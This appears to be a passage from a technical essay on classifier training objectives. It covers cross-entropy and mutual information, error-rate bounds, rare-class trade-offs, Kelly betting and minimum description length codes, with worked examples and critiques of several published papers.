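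Bridle suggested another way to understand the score. Suppose the network chose each label at random, using its output probabilities. The chance of getting every training label right would be the product of the probabilities given to the correct labels. The score is minus the logarithm of that product, which is also the length of Alice's message. The network that gives the shortest message is therefore the one most likely to reproduce the labels when it chooses at random.

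He then tested the approach on a problem with ten classes and two measurements per case, using a well-known set of vowel recordings. His classifier treated each class as a round cloud of points with a fixed width and an adjustable centre. Maximum likelihood puts each centre at the average of its class. Training on the new score moved the centres away from those averages, so the clouds fit the data less well but separated the classes better, and accuracy on unseen data rose from 68% to 78%. He also applied the approach to hidden Markov models by rewriting them as a recurrent network, which he admitted was "not very 'neural'".

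### Classifying without labels

Sometimes there are plenty of inputs but no labels. Bridle, Heading and MacKay, in *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'* (1991), wanted to use such inputs to improve an existing classifier or to find groups in data. They maximised the mutual information between the input X and a class C, which the network itself assigns with its output probabilities:

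$$I(X;C) = H(\bar q) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H\big(q(\cdot|x_i)\big)$$

where q̄ is the average of the network's outputs over all n inputs. The first term is large when the network uses all classes equally often, which Bridle and colleagues call being "fair". The second is small when it gives a clear answer for each input, which they call being "decisive". With two classes and four inputs, some possible results are:

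| Probability of class 1 for the four inputs | Entropy of the average output (bits) | Average entropy of the outputs (bits) | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The fair term rules out giving every input the same class. But every even split with completely confident answers gets the maximum score, including the last two rows, which group the inputs differently. There are about 10^299 ways to divide 1,000 photographs into two classes of 500. If half show cats and half show dogs, separating the animals scores 1 bit, and so does separating the photographs whose top-left pixel is brighter than the median from the rest.

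The criterion measures I(X;C) and makes no reference to the labels people care about, Y. The useful quantity is I(C;Y), which is 1 bit for the first way of sorting the photographs and probably close to zero for the second. Training without labels also changes I(X;C) itself, whereas training with labels can only raise a lower bound on a fixed quantity.

Bridle and colleagues demonstrated this by training a simple ten-class classifier on 30 points drawn from a single round cloud, which has no natural groups. The classifier's ten reference points moved outwards into a ring around the data, dividing the cloud into ten regions with roughly equal numbers of points. These regions look reasonable because a simple classifier can't produce contorted boundaries. A more flexible network could produce almost any boundaries and still get a perfect score, so Bridle and colleagues concluded that the criterion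 needs to be combined with a preference for simpler solutions.

### Whether the labels have to be balanced

Thirty years after Bridle's paper, Qin and colleagues proved that minimising softmax cross-entropy is equivalent to maximising mutual information, but only when the labels are balanced (equally common). *Neural Network Classifier as Mutual Information Evaluator* (Qin, Kim and Gedeon, 2021), a later version of their paper, correctly remarks that Bahl's paper did not show the link with softmax, but it doesn't cite Bridle, who had shown it. Bridle's argument needs only fixed label frequencies, so it is worth finding where Qin and colleagues' proof needs equal ones.

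They start from a form of the lower bound in which a network gives each input and label a score f(x,y):

$$I(X;Y) \ge E\left[\log_2\frac{e^{f(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}p(y')\,e^{f(x,y')}}\right]$$

Unlike the softmax denominator, this one weights each label by its frequency. Only the next step requires all K labels to be equally common. Every weight is then 1/K, and factoring it out of the sum turns the bound into log2 K minus the cross-entropy.

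The step is necessary only because the score is the network's raw output n_y. If we set f(x,y) = n_y − ln p(y), the weights in the denominator cancel, and the bound becomes H(Y) minus the cross-entropy for any label frequencies. So ordinary softmax training also maximises the bound when the data is unbalanced.

One remedy for unbalanced labels is to weight each term in the softmax denominator by its label's frequency. The output for label y then estimates p(y|x)/p(y), the factor by which the input changes the label's probability, and multiplying by p(y) gives p(y|x). The training objective is unchanged, up to a constant and a shift in the raw outputs, but picking the label with the largest output no longer always means picking the most probable label. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients and a test result raises the probability to 20%. The ratio is 20 for "sick" and about 0.8 for "healthy",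 so "sick" has the largest output even though the patient is probably healthy.

The results fit this explanation. Qin and colleagues removed 90% of the even digits from MNIST and compared the two kinds of softmax. The corrected version raised accuracy averaged over the ten classes from 95.05% to 96.30%, but overall accuracy only from 96.81% to 96.86%. On photographs of 200 bird species, with half the images removed for half the species, the class average rose from 84.63% to 87.69% and overall accuracy from 89.21% to 89.73%. The correction helps with rare classes, which may be what a user wants.

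Hu's mutual-information classifiers also favour rare classes, but for a different reason. They maximise the mutual information between the true label and the classifier's final decision, with no probabilities attached. If 10 of 1,000 patients are sick, a classifier that always answers "healthy" makes 10 errors, and its decisions carry no information about the labels. One that flags 50 patients, including all 10 sick ones, makes 40 errors, but its decisions carry 0.045 of the 0.081 bits in each label. Hu sees this as a way to balance the two kinds of error when nobody has specified how serious each one is. Unlike cross-entropy, mutual information stays the same if the classifier swaps all its answers, so a classifier that is always wrong about a yes/no label gets a perfect score.

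### A mutual-information loss with higher accuracy

In *Mutual Information Learned Classifiers*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) claim that mutual information is a better goal than cross-entropy. They argue that cross-entropy training learns only the conditional entropy H(Y|X), which is so small in many tasks that the networks' predictions don't reflect it and become overconfident. On MNIST, for example, they estimate about 0.1 nats of conditional entropy and 2.1 nats of mutual information.

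Cross-entropy estimates H(Y|X) from above. Mutual information is H(Y) − H(Y|X), and H(Y) is constant, so including it in the objective doesn't change how a network learns.

The loss they actually use has a second term:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} - \lambda\sum_y \hat p(y)\log \bar q(y)$$

Here p̂(y) is the share of label y in a batch of training cases, q̄(y) is the average probability the network gives that label over the batch, and λ is a weight. The second term is lowest when the average predictions match the label frequencies. Yi and colleagues believed they were the first to train with the label entropy, but their term closely resembles the "fair" term from 1991, except that it uses known label frequencies instead of favouring equal ones.

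With λ = 50, the new loss raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 83.2% for the ResNet-18 network and from 52.4% to 68.2% for EfficientNet-B0. It improved accuracy for all five networks tested on CIFAR-10 and all eight tested on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages of three runs that differed little, so the effect is probably real under these training conditions.

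It can't come from a better goal, though, because the two losses have the same ideal solution. The true probabilities p(y|x), which minimise cross-entropy, average to the label frequencies p(y) over all inputs, so they also minimise the second term, whatever λ is. Yi and colleagues describe the same ideal solution. For the nine-in-ten test with equally common labels, the average prediction is 0.5 at any level of confidence, so the second term is constant and the best confidence remains 0.9.

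The second term does not prevent memorisation either. If a network gives probability 1 to the label of every training example, its average predictions exactly match the label frequencies in the training data, so it minimises both terms on that data.

Ordinary training already satisfies the second term. Bridle showed that the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a raw output is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Most networks add an adjustable constant to each raw output, and the gradient for that constant is the sum of these differences over the training set. When training has converged, this sum is zero, so the average predictions match the label frequencies.

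The gain must therefore come from how the new loss behaves with a finite sample and limited training. In a batch of 256 images, a class that makes up a tenth of the data appears about 26 times, give or take 5. The second term pushes the network to match the counts in each batch, and its weight of 50 can make this effect strong. This could speed up learning or act as useful noise.

The training conditions left plenty of room for such an effect. Yi and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.001 throughout and used no weight decay or data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). With augmentation and a decreasing learning rate, ResNet-18 ordinarily exceeds 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, well above both of their figures.

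Another possible explanation is that Yi and colleagues treat two different formulas for the average prediction q̄(y) as equal. The first averages the network's probability for label y over all inputs, as above. The second adds up that probability only over the cases whose label is y, then divides by the total number of cases. They mostly use the first, so the second may be a slip, but if their code used the second, the extra term would be a second classification loss that rewards overconfidence. On the nine-in-ten test with λ = 50, the best confidence would be about 0.998 instead of 0.9, and Alice would save only 0.11 of the available 0.531 bits per label. Accuracy could still improve, but the network would extract less of the mutual information than one trained on cross-entropy alone.

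Tuning the learning rate separately for each loss, with the usual augmentation, would show how much of the gain survives.

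## Bits saved compared with errors avoided

Most people judge a classifier by its mistakes, and few want to compress the labels. The choice between these goals matters because an input that carries more information about the label can lead to more errors than one that carries less. Mutual information sets upper and lower bounds on the error rate, but they are too loose to rule this out.

### Bounds on the error rate

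Suppose Bob guesses each label from its input, and a share e of his guesses are wrong. Alice can correct him by marking the wrong guesses and then naming the right label for each. The marks take at most h(e) bits per label, where h(e) = −e log2 e − (1−e) log2(1−e) is the entropy of a yes/no outcome with probability e. Each correction takes at most log2(K−1) bits, because K−1 labels remain. Bob then knows every label, so Alice can't have used fewer than H(Y|X) bits on average. This gives *Fano's inequality*:

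$$H(Y|X) \le h(e) + e\log_2(K-1)$$

The inequality holds for every rule, so it gives a lower limit on the *Bayes error*, the lowest error rate any rule using the input can reach. For ten equally common classes, *Fano's inequality or why your features have to be informative* calculates that 90% accuracy requires the input to provide at least 2.54 of the 3.32 bits in each label.

The upper limit is the *Hellman–Raviv bound*, which Hu credits to Kovalevskij:

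$$\text{Bayes error} \le \tfrac{1}{2}H(Y|X)$$

If there are two labels and the best guess for some input is wrong with probability e, the label has h(e) bits of entropy left. This is at least 2e, because e is between 0 and 1/2. At least 2e bits also remain when there are more labels. Averaging over inputs gives the bound: the average remaining entropy, in bits, is at least twice the error rate of the best guesses.

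Two inputs with the same mutual information can have Bayes errors at opposite ends of this range. The nine-in-ten test has 0.531 bits of mutual information with a balanced yes/no label, and its Bayes error is 10%, exactly Fano's limit. An all-or-nothing input that reveals the label in 53.1% of cases and is blank in the rest also has 0.531 bits. But Bob has to guess in the blank cases and gets half of them wrong, so the Bayes error is 23.4%, exactly the Hellman–Raviv limit.

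If the all-or-nothing input revealed 60% of the labels, it would carry 0.6 bits and still lead to 20% errors, twice as many as the less informative nine-in-ten test. Only an input with at least 0.8 bits is certain to do as well as that test. With more classes, the same number of bits allows a wider range of error rates. An input with 2.54 bits about ten equally common classes could leave a Bayes error of 10%, but the error could also be 39% if the input usually narrowed the label down to two equally likely classes and otherwise revealed it.

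These bounds apply to the best possible rule, but a cruder one holds for any particular classifier. Whenever the classifier's most probable label is wrong, it has given the true label a probability of at most 1/2, so Alice needs at least one bit to send it. The error rate is therefore never higher than the cross-entropy in bits, and a classifier with a cross-entropy of 0.05 bits is wrong at most 5% of the time.

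A classifier whose probabilities are nearly right has close to the lowest possible error rate, but small errors in the probabilities can still raise the error rate by several percentage points. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, derive bounds on this increase for all *proper* losses, meaning losses that are lowest on average at the true probabilities. For log loss and two labels, a classifier that loses D bits per label to wrong probabilities exceeds the Bayes error by at most about 1.18√D. A loss of 0.01 bits per label can therefore lower accuracy by almost 12 percentage points. This happens if the true probability of yes is 0.559 in every case and the classifier puts it at 0.499. The classifier then predicts no and is wrong 55.9% of the time, while always predicting yes would be wrong 44.1% of the time.

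### Rare classes

Accuracy and information disagree most when one class is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are rare, so each label has an entropy of 0.286 bits. Here the information is the mutual information between the true label and the classifier's final answer:

| Classifier | Rare cases caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Information in the answers (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "common" | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
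| Cautious | 20 | 0 | 97% | 0.093 |
| Sensitive | 50 | 95 | 90.5% | 0.152 |
| Always wrong | 0 | 950 | 0% | 0.286 |

The sensitive classifier makes almost twice as many errors as the one that always answers "common", although its answers carry 0.152 bits, over half of the information in the labels. Only 34% of the 145 cases it flags are rare, so someone who wants as few errors as possible should treat even flagged cases as common. Their error rate will then be 5%, the same as without the flags.

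Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno use the term "accuracy paradox" for the fact that a classifier with lower accuracy can have more predictive power. They examined every possible *confusion matrix*, a table of true labels against a classifier's answers, for two, three and four classes, and found that highly accurate classifiers may fail to capture much of the information in the labels. Hu reports that MacKay, one of Bridle's co-authors on classifying without labels, had earlier worked through several confusion matrices and suggested ranking classifiers by mutual information.

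That ranking correctly puts the sensitive classifier above the one that ignores its input. But it also puts the always-wrong classifier at the top, since swapping all the answers leaves mutual information unchanged. With ten digits, the mutual information of a classifier with zero accuracy depends on how it is wrong. If it always names the next digit up, its answers carry all 3.32 bits. If it picks one of the nine wrong digits at random, they carry 0.152 bits. Mutual information measures what a reader could work out from the answers after learning how they relate to the labels, which is little help to someone who acts on the answers without reinterpreting them.

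### Fewest errors or most information

Hu compared classifiers that minimise errors with classifiers that maximise the information in their outputs, assuming that the true distributions are known. In one example, each case has a single measurement, which is normally distributed with a mean of −1 for the common class, a mean of 1 for the rare class and a standard deviation of 1 for both. Each classifier has its own threshold and labels a case "rare" if the measurement is above it. The last column, calculated from Hu's thresholds, shows how many false alarms would have to be as bad as one miss for the information-maximising threshold to be the best choice.

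| Share of rare class | Rare cases missed, fewest errors | Rare cases missed, most information | Total errors, fewest errors | Total errors, most information | Implied cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 1 |
| 10% | 53.9% | 26.4% | 7.0% | 10.4% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 90.3% | 33.1% | 0.95% | 6.2% | 32 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 34.5% | 0.01% | 5.5% | 3,000 |

Hu proves that, for bell curves like these, the share of rare cases missed by the error-minimising classifier approaches 100% as the class becomes rarer. The classifier labels a case as rare only if its measurement is so much more probable under the rare class that this outweighs the difference in frequency. When one case in 10,000 is rare, the measurement must be more than 9,999 times as probable under the rare class as under the common one, and such measurements almost never occur. If the two classes produced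 entirely different measurements, the classifier would find the rare cases however few there were.

The information-maximising classifier still catches about two thirds of the rare cases. In 10,000 cases, 100 of them rare, it catches 67 and raises about 585 false alarms, while the error-minimising classifier catches 10 and raises 5. Which is better depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

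Hu regards the second method as objective, "letting the data speak for itself", but the implied penalties in the table are hard to defend. They rise from 1 to 3,000 purely because the class becomes rarer, although the harm from missing a case need not change. They also depend on the shape of the data. In another of Hu's examples, the classes are equally common but one has twice the spread of the other, and the information-maximising classifier treats missing the narrower class as twice as bad as missing the wider one.

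Maximising information can more than double the error rate. Hu also tried two classes whose measurements follow bell curves with the same centre, where the class with the smaller spread makes up 20% of cases. The other class is more probable at every measurement, so the error-minimising classifier never picks the rarer one and is wrong on 20% of cases. The information-maximising classifier misses less than 8% of the rarer class, and its answers carry 0.058 bits about each label, but it is wrong on 51.4% of all cases, more often than a coin toss would be. Hu thinks the low miss rate makes this result meaningful in applications, which might be true for detecting a faint signal in noise but not for filtering spam.

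### The option to abstain

Some classifiers can abstain and pass a case to a person. The error rate alone can't guide this choice, because a classifier that always abstains makes no errors. C. K. Chow, an early researcher in pattern recognition, therefore assigned a penalty to each abstention. If that penalty is a fraction t of the penalty for an error, the classifier should abstain whenever the probability of its most likely label is below 1 − t.

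An information-maximising classifier treats "don't know" as one more answer, and maximising the information determines when it gives that answer. Hu's example, adapted from Chow, has two equally common classes. Measurements for class 1 are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and those for class 2 from 0.5 to 2.5. The class is certain except in the overlap, from 0.5 to 1, which contains 37.5% of cases. In the overlap, class 1 has a probability of 2/3.

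| Answer in the overlap | Errors | Abstentions | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 12.5% | 0 | 0.549 |
| Class 2 | 25% | 0 | 0.311 |
| Don't know | 0 | 37.5% | 0.656 |

Abstaining carries the most information. It preserves everything the measurement reveals about the class, because the three possible answers match the three probabilities that class 1 can have (1, 2/3 and 0). Under Chow's rule, though, abstaining is worthwhile only if it is less than a third as bad as an error. If a specialist has to examine every doubtful case, the time this takes, which mutual information doesn't measure, could easily make answering "class 1" the better choice.

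### When the costs are known

If the losses from errors and abstentions are known exactly, the classifier should minimise expected loss, as Hu also recommends. This is easy with a classifier that gives probabilities, because the losses can be applied to its output afterwards. If missing a rare case is r times as bad as a false alarm, flagging every case whose probability of being rare exceeds 1/(1+r) minimises expected loss. With r = 10 the threshold is 9%, so it makes sense to act on the sensitive classifier's flags, which are right 34% of the time. The 95 false alarms then give a loss of 95 units, while missing all 50 rare cases would give a loss of 500.

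Costs can also reverse the order of two inputs. For a balanced yes/no label, and with one unit for each false alarm, the lowest possible costs per 1,000 cases are:

| A miss costs | No input | Nine-in-ten test | All-or-nothing input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 500 | 100 | 234 |
| 5 units | 500 | 300 | 234 |
| 10 units | 500 | 500 | 234 |

When a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the chance of a yes is too high to ignore even after a negative result from the nine-in-ten test. It is best to treat every case as a yes, so the test doesn't help. The all-or-nothing input still helps, because it rules out yes in about a quarter of cases. It is the better input whenever a miss is more than about 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Both inputs carry 0.531 bits, so mutual information can't be used to choose between them.

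### Arguments for log loss

A user who knows how bad each kind of error is has little reason to judge a classifier by bits saved. But people often train a classifier without knowing this, or train it for many users at once. They still need a loss function, and there are two well-known arguments for using log loss.

Shannon's coding theorem gives mutual information a practical meaning for anyone who encodes messages, but engineers were also using it where nobody encoded anything, for example to design radar detectors. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), Kelly looked for a meaning it could have in such cases without introducing an arbitrary cost function. He imagined a gambler who receives results over a private wire before they become public and can still bet at the original odds.

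Suppose yes and no are equally likely, a winning bet doubles the stake, and the wire is right nine times in ten. The gambler divides all of their money between the two outcomes on every round, with 90% on the outcome the wire indicates and 10% on the other. When the wire is right, their capital grows by a factor of 1.8, and when it is wrong, it shrinks to 0.2 of what it was. The average of the logarithm of these factors is

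$$0.9\log_2 1.8 + 0.1\log_2 0.2 = 0.531$$

which is the mutual information. After ten rounds with one error, the gambler has about 40 times the original money.

If a winning bet on y pays 1/p(y) times the stake, and a gambler divides their money according to a classifier's probabilities, each round multiplies their capital by q(y|x)/p(y). The average logarithm of this factor is H(Y) minus the cross-entropy, so the capital's growth rate equals the bits Alice would save with the same classifier. When the classifier's confidence is 0.99, the growth rate falls to 0.323, and at 0.9999 the gambler loses money in the long run.

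Staking everything on the indicated outcome gives the highest average winnings, because each round multiplies the expected capital by 1.8. But the first error ruins the gambler, and the chance of 100 rounds without an error is about 1 in 38,000. Ruin corresponds to the infinite code length of a label to which a classifier gave probability zero.

Kelly's gambler would value the nine-in-ten wire and an all-or-nothing wire equally, because capital grows at a rate of 0.531 with either one if the winnings are reinvested. A gambler who stakes at most one dollar each time wins an average of 80 cents per round with the nine-in-ten wire and only 53 cents with the all-or-nothing wire. These averages are 1 − 2e, where e is the Bayes error, so this gambler's average winnings depend only on the error rate. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* avoids an arbitrary cost function, but it still assumes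 a particular goal, long-run growth, and stakes seldom compound in medicine or spam filtering.

The other argument is a theorem by Jiao and colleagues. It shows that, with three or more labels, only mutual information meets their requirement that erasing irrelevant detail from the labels must not make an input look more useful. The error rate does not meet this requirement. When the clerk marks each yes label "yes-a" or "yes-b" at random, the nine-in-ten test reduces the lowest error rate from 50% to 32.5%. Erasing the marks makes the same test look more useful, because it then reduces the rate from 50% to 10%.

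With only two labels, the reduction in error rate also meets the requirement, so the argument doesn't settle whether to count bits or errors.

The requirement also rules out every loss that penalizes some errors more than others, including some that people have good reason to use. Swapping the names of two labels loses no information, so under the requirement the swap must leave the benefit of knowing the input unchanged. But if missing a sick patient is ten times as bad as a false alarm, it matters which patients are labeled "sick".

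### A measure of information for every loss

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a broader definition of information in 1962. Let U(p) be the lowest average loss for someone who knows only that yes has probability p. If yes has frequency π overall and probability η(x) given input x, the information in the input is

$$U(\pi) - E\big[U(\eta(X))\big]$$

With log loss, U is the entropy and this is the mutual information. If the loss counts errors, U(p) is the smaller of p and 1 − p, and the information is the fall in the lowest possible error rate, as *On f-Divergences* (2018) explains. In the rare-class example, the flags provide 0.152 bits of mutual information but do not reduce the lowest possible error rate.

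Reid and Williamson argue that neither deserves to be called the true measure. Shannon designed his for communication, and they see "no fundamental reason" why it should be the only one that makes sense for learning. They also show how the measures relate to each other. Every proper loss for two labels is a weighted mixture of simple losses, each of which belongs to a user who acts when the probability of yes exceeds some threshold c. For this user a miss costs 1 − c and a false alarm costs c. The loss functions differ only in how much weight they give to each threshold:

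| Loss | Weight on threshold c |
|---|---|
| Error rate | All on c = 1/2 |
| Brier score | The same for every c |
| Log loss | Proportional to 1/(c(1−c)) |

Minimising log loss is thus like serving a population of users who act at different probability thresholds, with the most weight on those whose thresholds are near 0 or 1. A threshold of 0.01 has about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 1/2. This is why log loss penalises overconfidence so heavily. Changing a predicted probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes no difference to someone with a threshold of 1/2, but it could badly mislead someone who wants to act on a risk of one in a thousand.

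It also explains the two inputs with equal information. Users with thresholds between about 0.21 and 0.79 gain more from the nine-in-ten test, and everyone else gains more from the all-or-nothing input. Under the weights of log loss, these differences in gain cancel exactly. The Brier score improves more with the nine-in-ten test, by 0.32 compared with 0.27.

David Blackwell showed in the 1950s that one input is at least as good as another for every user exactly when the second is equivalent to a noisy copy of the first. The clerk's faulty copy of the test result is an example. Two such inputs have the same order under every proper loss, so the choice of loss can affect the order only when neither input is equivalent to a noisy copy of the other.

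For a classifier with many users, or unknown ones, log loss seems a sensible default, since each user can apply their own decision threshold to good probabilities. But using log loss is still a choice about how much weight to give each threshold. If every user has a threshold near 1/2, much of what improves log loss doesn't help them.

### Representations that lose information but not accuracy

Engineers often replace an input with a shorter representation and then classify from that. If the representation keeps all the information about the label, it gives the same label probabilities as the input, so it has the same Bayes error. In practice, a representation loses a little of this information. Silva, Tobar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Studying the Interplay between Information Loss and Operation Loss in Representations* that if the loss tends to zero over a series of representations,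 the lowest error rate achievable from each one tends to the Bayes error of the original input.

They also prove that classification doesn't require keeping all the information. Let Ỹ be the answer of the best possible classifier on the original input. The representations U only have to keep the information Ỹ contains about the label, so that I(Ỹ;Y|U) tends to zero. If only one rule reaches the Bayes error, this weaker condition is also necessary.

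Their example has two equally common classes whose measurements follow bell curves centred at K and −K. The representation records only whether a measurement is clearly positive, clearly negative or in a narrow band around zero. As the band shrinks to nothing, only the sign remains. The best classifier uses only the sign, so the error rate reaches the Bayes error even though the representation still loses information about the class. With centres at 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1, as in Hu's balanced example, the measurement carries about 0.49 bits of this information and its sign about 0.37. Keeping only the sign therefore loses about a quarter of the information but leaves the error rate at 15.9%.

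Silva and colleagues point out that checking the weaker condition requires the best classifier's answers, which a learner doesn't have. They therefore replace those answers with a transformation known in advance to leave the label unchanged. If rotating an image never changes its label, for instance, a representation only has to keep the information about the label that doesn't depend on the image's orientation.

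Even a representation that meets the condition is safe only when all errors count equally. Suppose the class centred at 1 is "sick", and missing a sick patient is ten times as bad as a false alarm. A patient with a negative measurement still has a 15.9% chance of being sick, which is above the 9% threshold for treatment, so a doctor who knows only the sign must treat everyone. If each false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the total loss is 500 per 1,000 patients. With the full measurement, the doctor can leave patients untreated if their results are well below zero, and the loss falls to about 359.

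## The cost of describing the model

So far, we have assumed that Bob already has the classifier. In practice, Alice trains it on the labels he lacks, so she has to get it to him somehow. The *description length* of the training labels is the total number of bits she needs to send them, including any bits needed to convey the model. A network that has merely memorised the labels therefore saves no bits, since its weights contain them.

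### Sending the model first

The most direct method is a *two-part code*. Alice sends the model's parameters θ and then encodes the labels with that model's probabilities:

$$L_{\text{two-part}} = L(\theta) - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 q_\theta(y_i|x_i)$$

Here L(θ) is the number of bits she uses for the parameters. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen developed the *minimum description length principle*, which is to choose the model with the lowest total.

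Suppose 900 of 1,000 results from the nine-in-ten test match the label. Alice and Bob have agreed to assign a fixed probability to the label that matches the test result, but Bob doesn't know its value. With a probability of 0.9, the labels take 469 bits, and sending 0.9 as an ordinary 32-bit number brings the total to 501. Alice doesn't need that much precision. If she and Bob agree on 32 evenly spaced values, she can send the nearest one, 0.891, in 5 bits. The rounding adds less than one bit to the labels, so the total is about 475. Another bit of precision would increase the total, because it would save less than one bit on the labels.

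Neural networks make this much harder because they have so many parameters. Blier and Ollivier point out that a million weights at 32 bits each take 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as are needed to encode the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 without a model.

### Choosing a decision tree

*Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Quinlan and Rivest, 1989) uses a two-part code to decide how large a decision tree should be. In its setup, two people have the same table, but one copy lacks the labels. The best tree is the one that lets the person with the labels send them to the other in the fewest bits.

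Their code describes the tree node by node. One digit marks each node as a split or a leaf, and is followed by the split's attribute or the leaf's predicted label. After the tree, the code lists the exceptions at each leaf, giving the number of cases whose label differs from the prediction and identifying those cases.

They tried this on Quinlan's table of 14 days. The tree that ID3 builds classifies all 14 correctly with three splits and five leaves. Its shape takes 8 bits, the attribute names 5.17 and the predicted labels 5. Another 5.59 bits go on telling the receiver that no leaf has any exceptions. The same code gives these lengths for smaller trees:

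| Tree | Bits for the tree | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leaf, always "yes" | 2 | 13.97 | 15.97 |
| Split on humidity | 7 | 11.94 | 18.94 |
| Split on outlook | 9 | 11.40 | 20.40 |
| Full tree, no errors | 18.17 | 5.59 | 23.75 |

Sending the column directly takes 14 bits, so none of the trees shortens the message. Quinlan and Rivest conclude that 14 days are too few to justify any split, and that the best prediction for a new day is "yes". Splitting on humidity also gives a shorter message than splitting on outlook, although outlook has the larger information gain, because outlook's three-way split takes more bits to describe. The date, which had the largest gain of all, would need about 31 bits for its fourteen leaves.

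More data can reverse the order. If the same pattern held over 140 days, the full tree would still take 18.17 bits and its empty lists of exceptions would take about 19, for a total of about 37. The single leaf would take about 136 bits.

On six larger datasets, Quinlan and Rivest compared their trees with those of C4, a successor to ID3. Their trees had higher error rates on five of the six, though often only slightly. The gap was widest on two datasets, where their trees had error rates of 17.9% and 20.5%, against 13.6% and 14.9% for C4. They suspected that their code wasted bits on describing trees, which would penalize larger trees too heavily. Counting the bits for exceptions twice lowered their error rates on these two datasets to 11.5% and 13.5%, but they had little theoretical reason for doing so.

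A two-part code depends on how we choose to encode the model, and the data don't determine that choice. Using t bits to encode a tree amounts to giving it a prior probability of about 2^(−t), so a wasteful code amounts to a prior that favours overly simple models.

### Sending imprecise weights

Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, looked for a way to send a network in fewer bits. Many weights can change a little without affecting the predictions much, so specifying them exactly wastes bits. Their solution, the *variational code*, relies on a trick called *bits back*. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit Wallace with introducing the trick in 1990.

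Alice and Bob first agree on a prior distribution α over the weights. Training gives Alice another distribution, β, which is narrow for weights that matter and wide for the others. She uses a string of random bits to pick precise weights from β, and sends them in a code based on α. Then she sends the labels, encoded using the network with those weights.

Once Bob has the labels, he can run Alice's training procedure himself and obtain β. Since he also knows which weights she picked, he can work out the random bits that led to them. Those bits could have been part of some other message that Alice wanted to send anyway, so she can subtract them from the cost. On average, what remains is

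$$L_{\text{var}} = D(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + E_{\theta\sim\beta}\left[-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 q_\theta(y_i|x_i)\right]$$

The divergence is the net price of the weights. A weight whose distribution is the same after training as before is free.

For the 1,000 test results, suppose every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely under the prior. After training, the distribution of β is centred near 0.9 with a standard deviation of about 0.01. Alice picks a value to six decimal places, which takes 19.9 bits to send, and Bob recovers 15.3 random bits, so describing β takes a net 4.7 bits. The labels take 469.7 bits on average, slightly more than they would with the best value of β, because the value she picks is usually a little off. The total is about 474 bits.

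Hinton and van Camp tested the method on predicting how effective a molecule is from 128 measurements, using a network with 521 weights and only 105 training cases. The output was a number, so the message contained the network's errors instead of class labels. When they trained the network without counting the bits needed to describe its weights, its squared error was 97% of the error from always guessing the average. Counting those bits reduced this to 29%, slightly better than the 32% they got from ordinary weight decay, which penalises large weights.

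But the network with the shortest description was a useless one whose output was always close to the average. They had avoided it only by gradually increasing the penalty on the weights during training. They called this "a serious embarrassment" for either the minimum description length principle or their way of describing weights. With 105 cases, a short description of the weights may have saved more bits than good predictions.

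### Sending no weights

Alice can also avoid sending parameters altogether. In a *prequential code*, she encodes each label with a model trained only on the labels she has already sent:

$$L_{\text{preq}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 q_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i|x_i)$$

Here θ_{i−1} stands for the parameters after training on the first i − 1 labels. Bob has those labels too, so he can train the same model and decode the next label with it. Then both add the new label to their training data and continue.

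Suppose there are five labels, and the model has to learn how often the test result matches the label. It uses Laplace's rule of succession, which says that if s of the first t results matched, the next one matches with probability (s + 1)/(t + 2).

| Case | Test result | Label | Probability of a match | Probability of the true label | Cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.000 |
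| 2 | no | no | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.585 |
| 3 | yes | yes | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.415 |
| 4 | no | yes | 4/5 | 1/5 | 2.322 |
| 5 | yes | yes | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.585 |

The total is 4.907 bits, hardly less than the 5 bits Alice would need without the test. The first label takes a full bit because the model has no data yet. The fourth takes more than two because the test was right on the first three labels, so the model gave a low probability to an error by the test. Quinlan and Rivest note that Laplace's rule always takes exactly as many bits as first sending the number of exceptions and then their positions. Here the number can be anything from 0 to 5, which takes log2 6 = 2.585 bits, and the position of the single exception takes log2 5 = 2.322.

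For 1,000 labels with 900 matches the prequential code takes 474 bits, about 5 more than if Bob had known the probability from the start. Those extra bits are the price of learning it. (Researchers measure this price in two ways. *Prequential regret* subtracts what the final model would need for the same labels, and *excess description length*, the subject of *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), subtracts what it would need for as many fresh ones.)

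So the three codes agree to within about a bit on this example. Theory predicts such agreement for simple models. Under strong assumptions, according to Blier and Ollivier, the two-part code, the prequential code and the ideal code that the variational one approximates all take roughly

$$nH(Y|X) + \frac{d}{2}\log_2 n \text{ bits}$$

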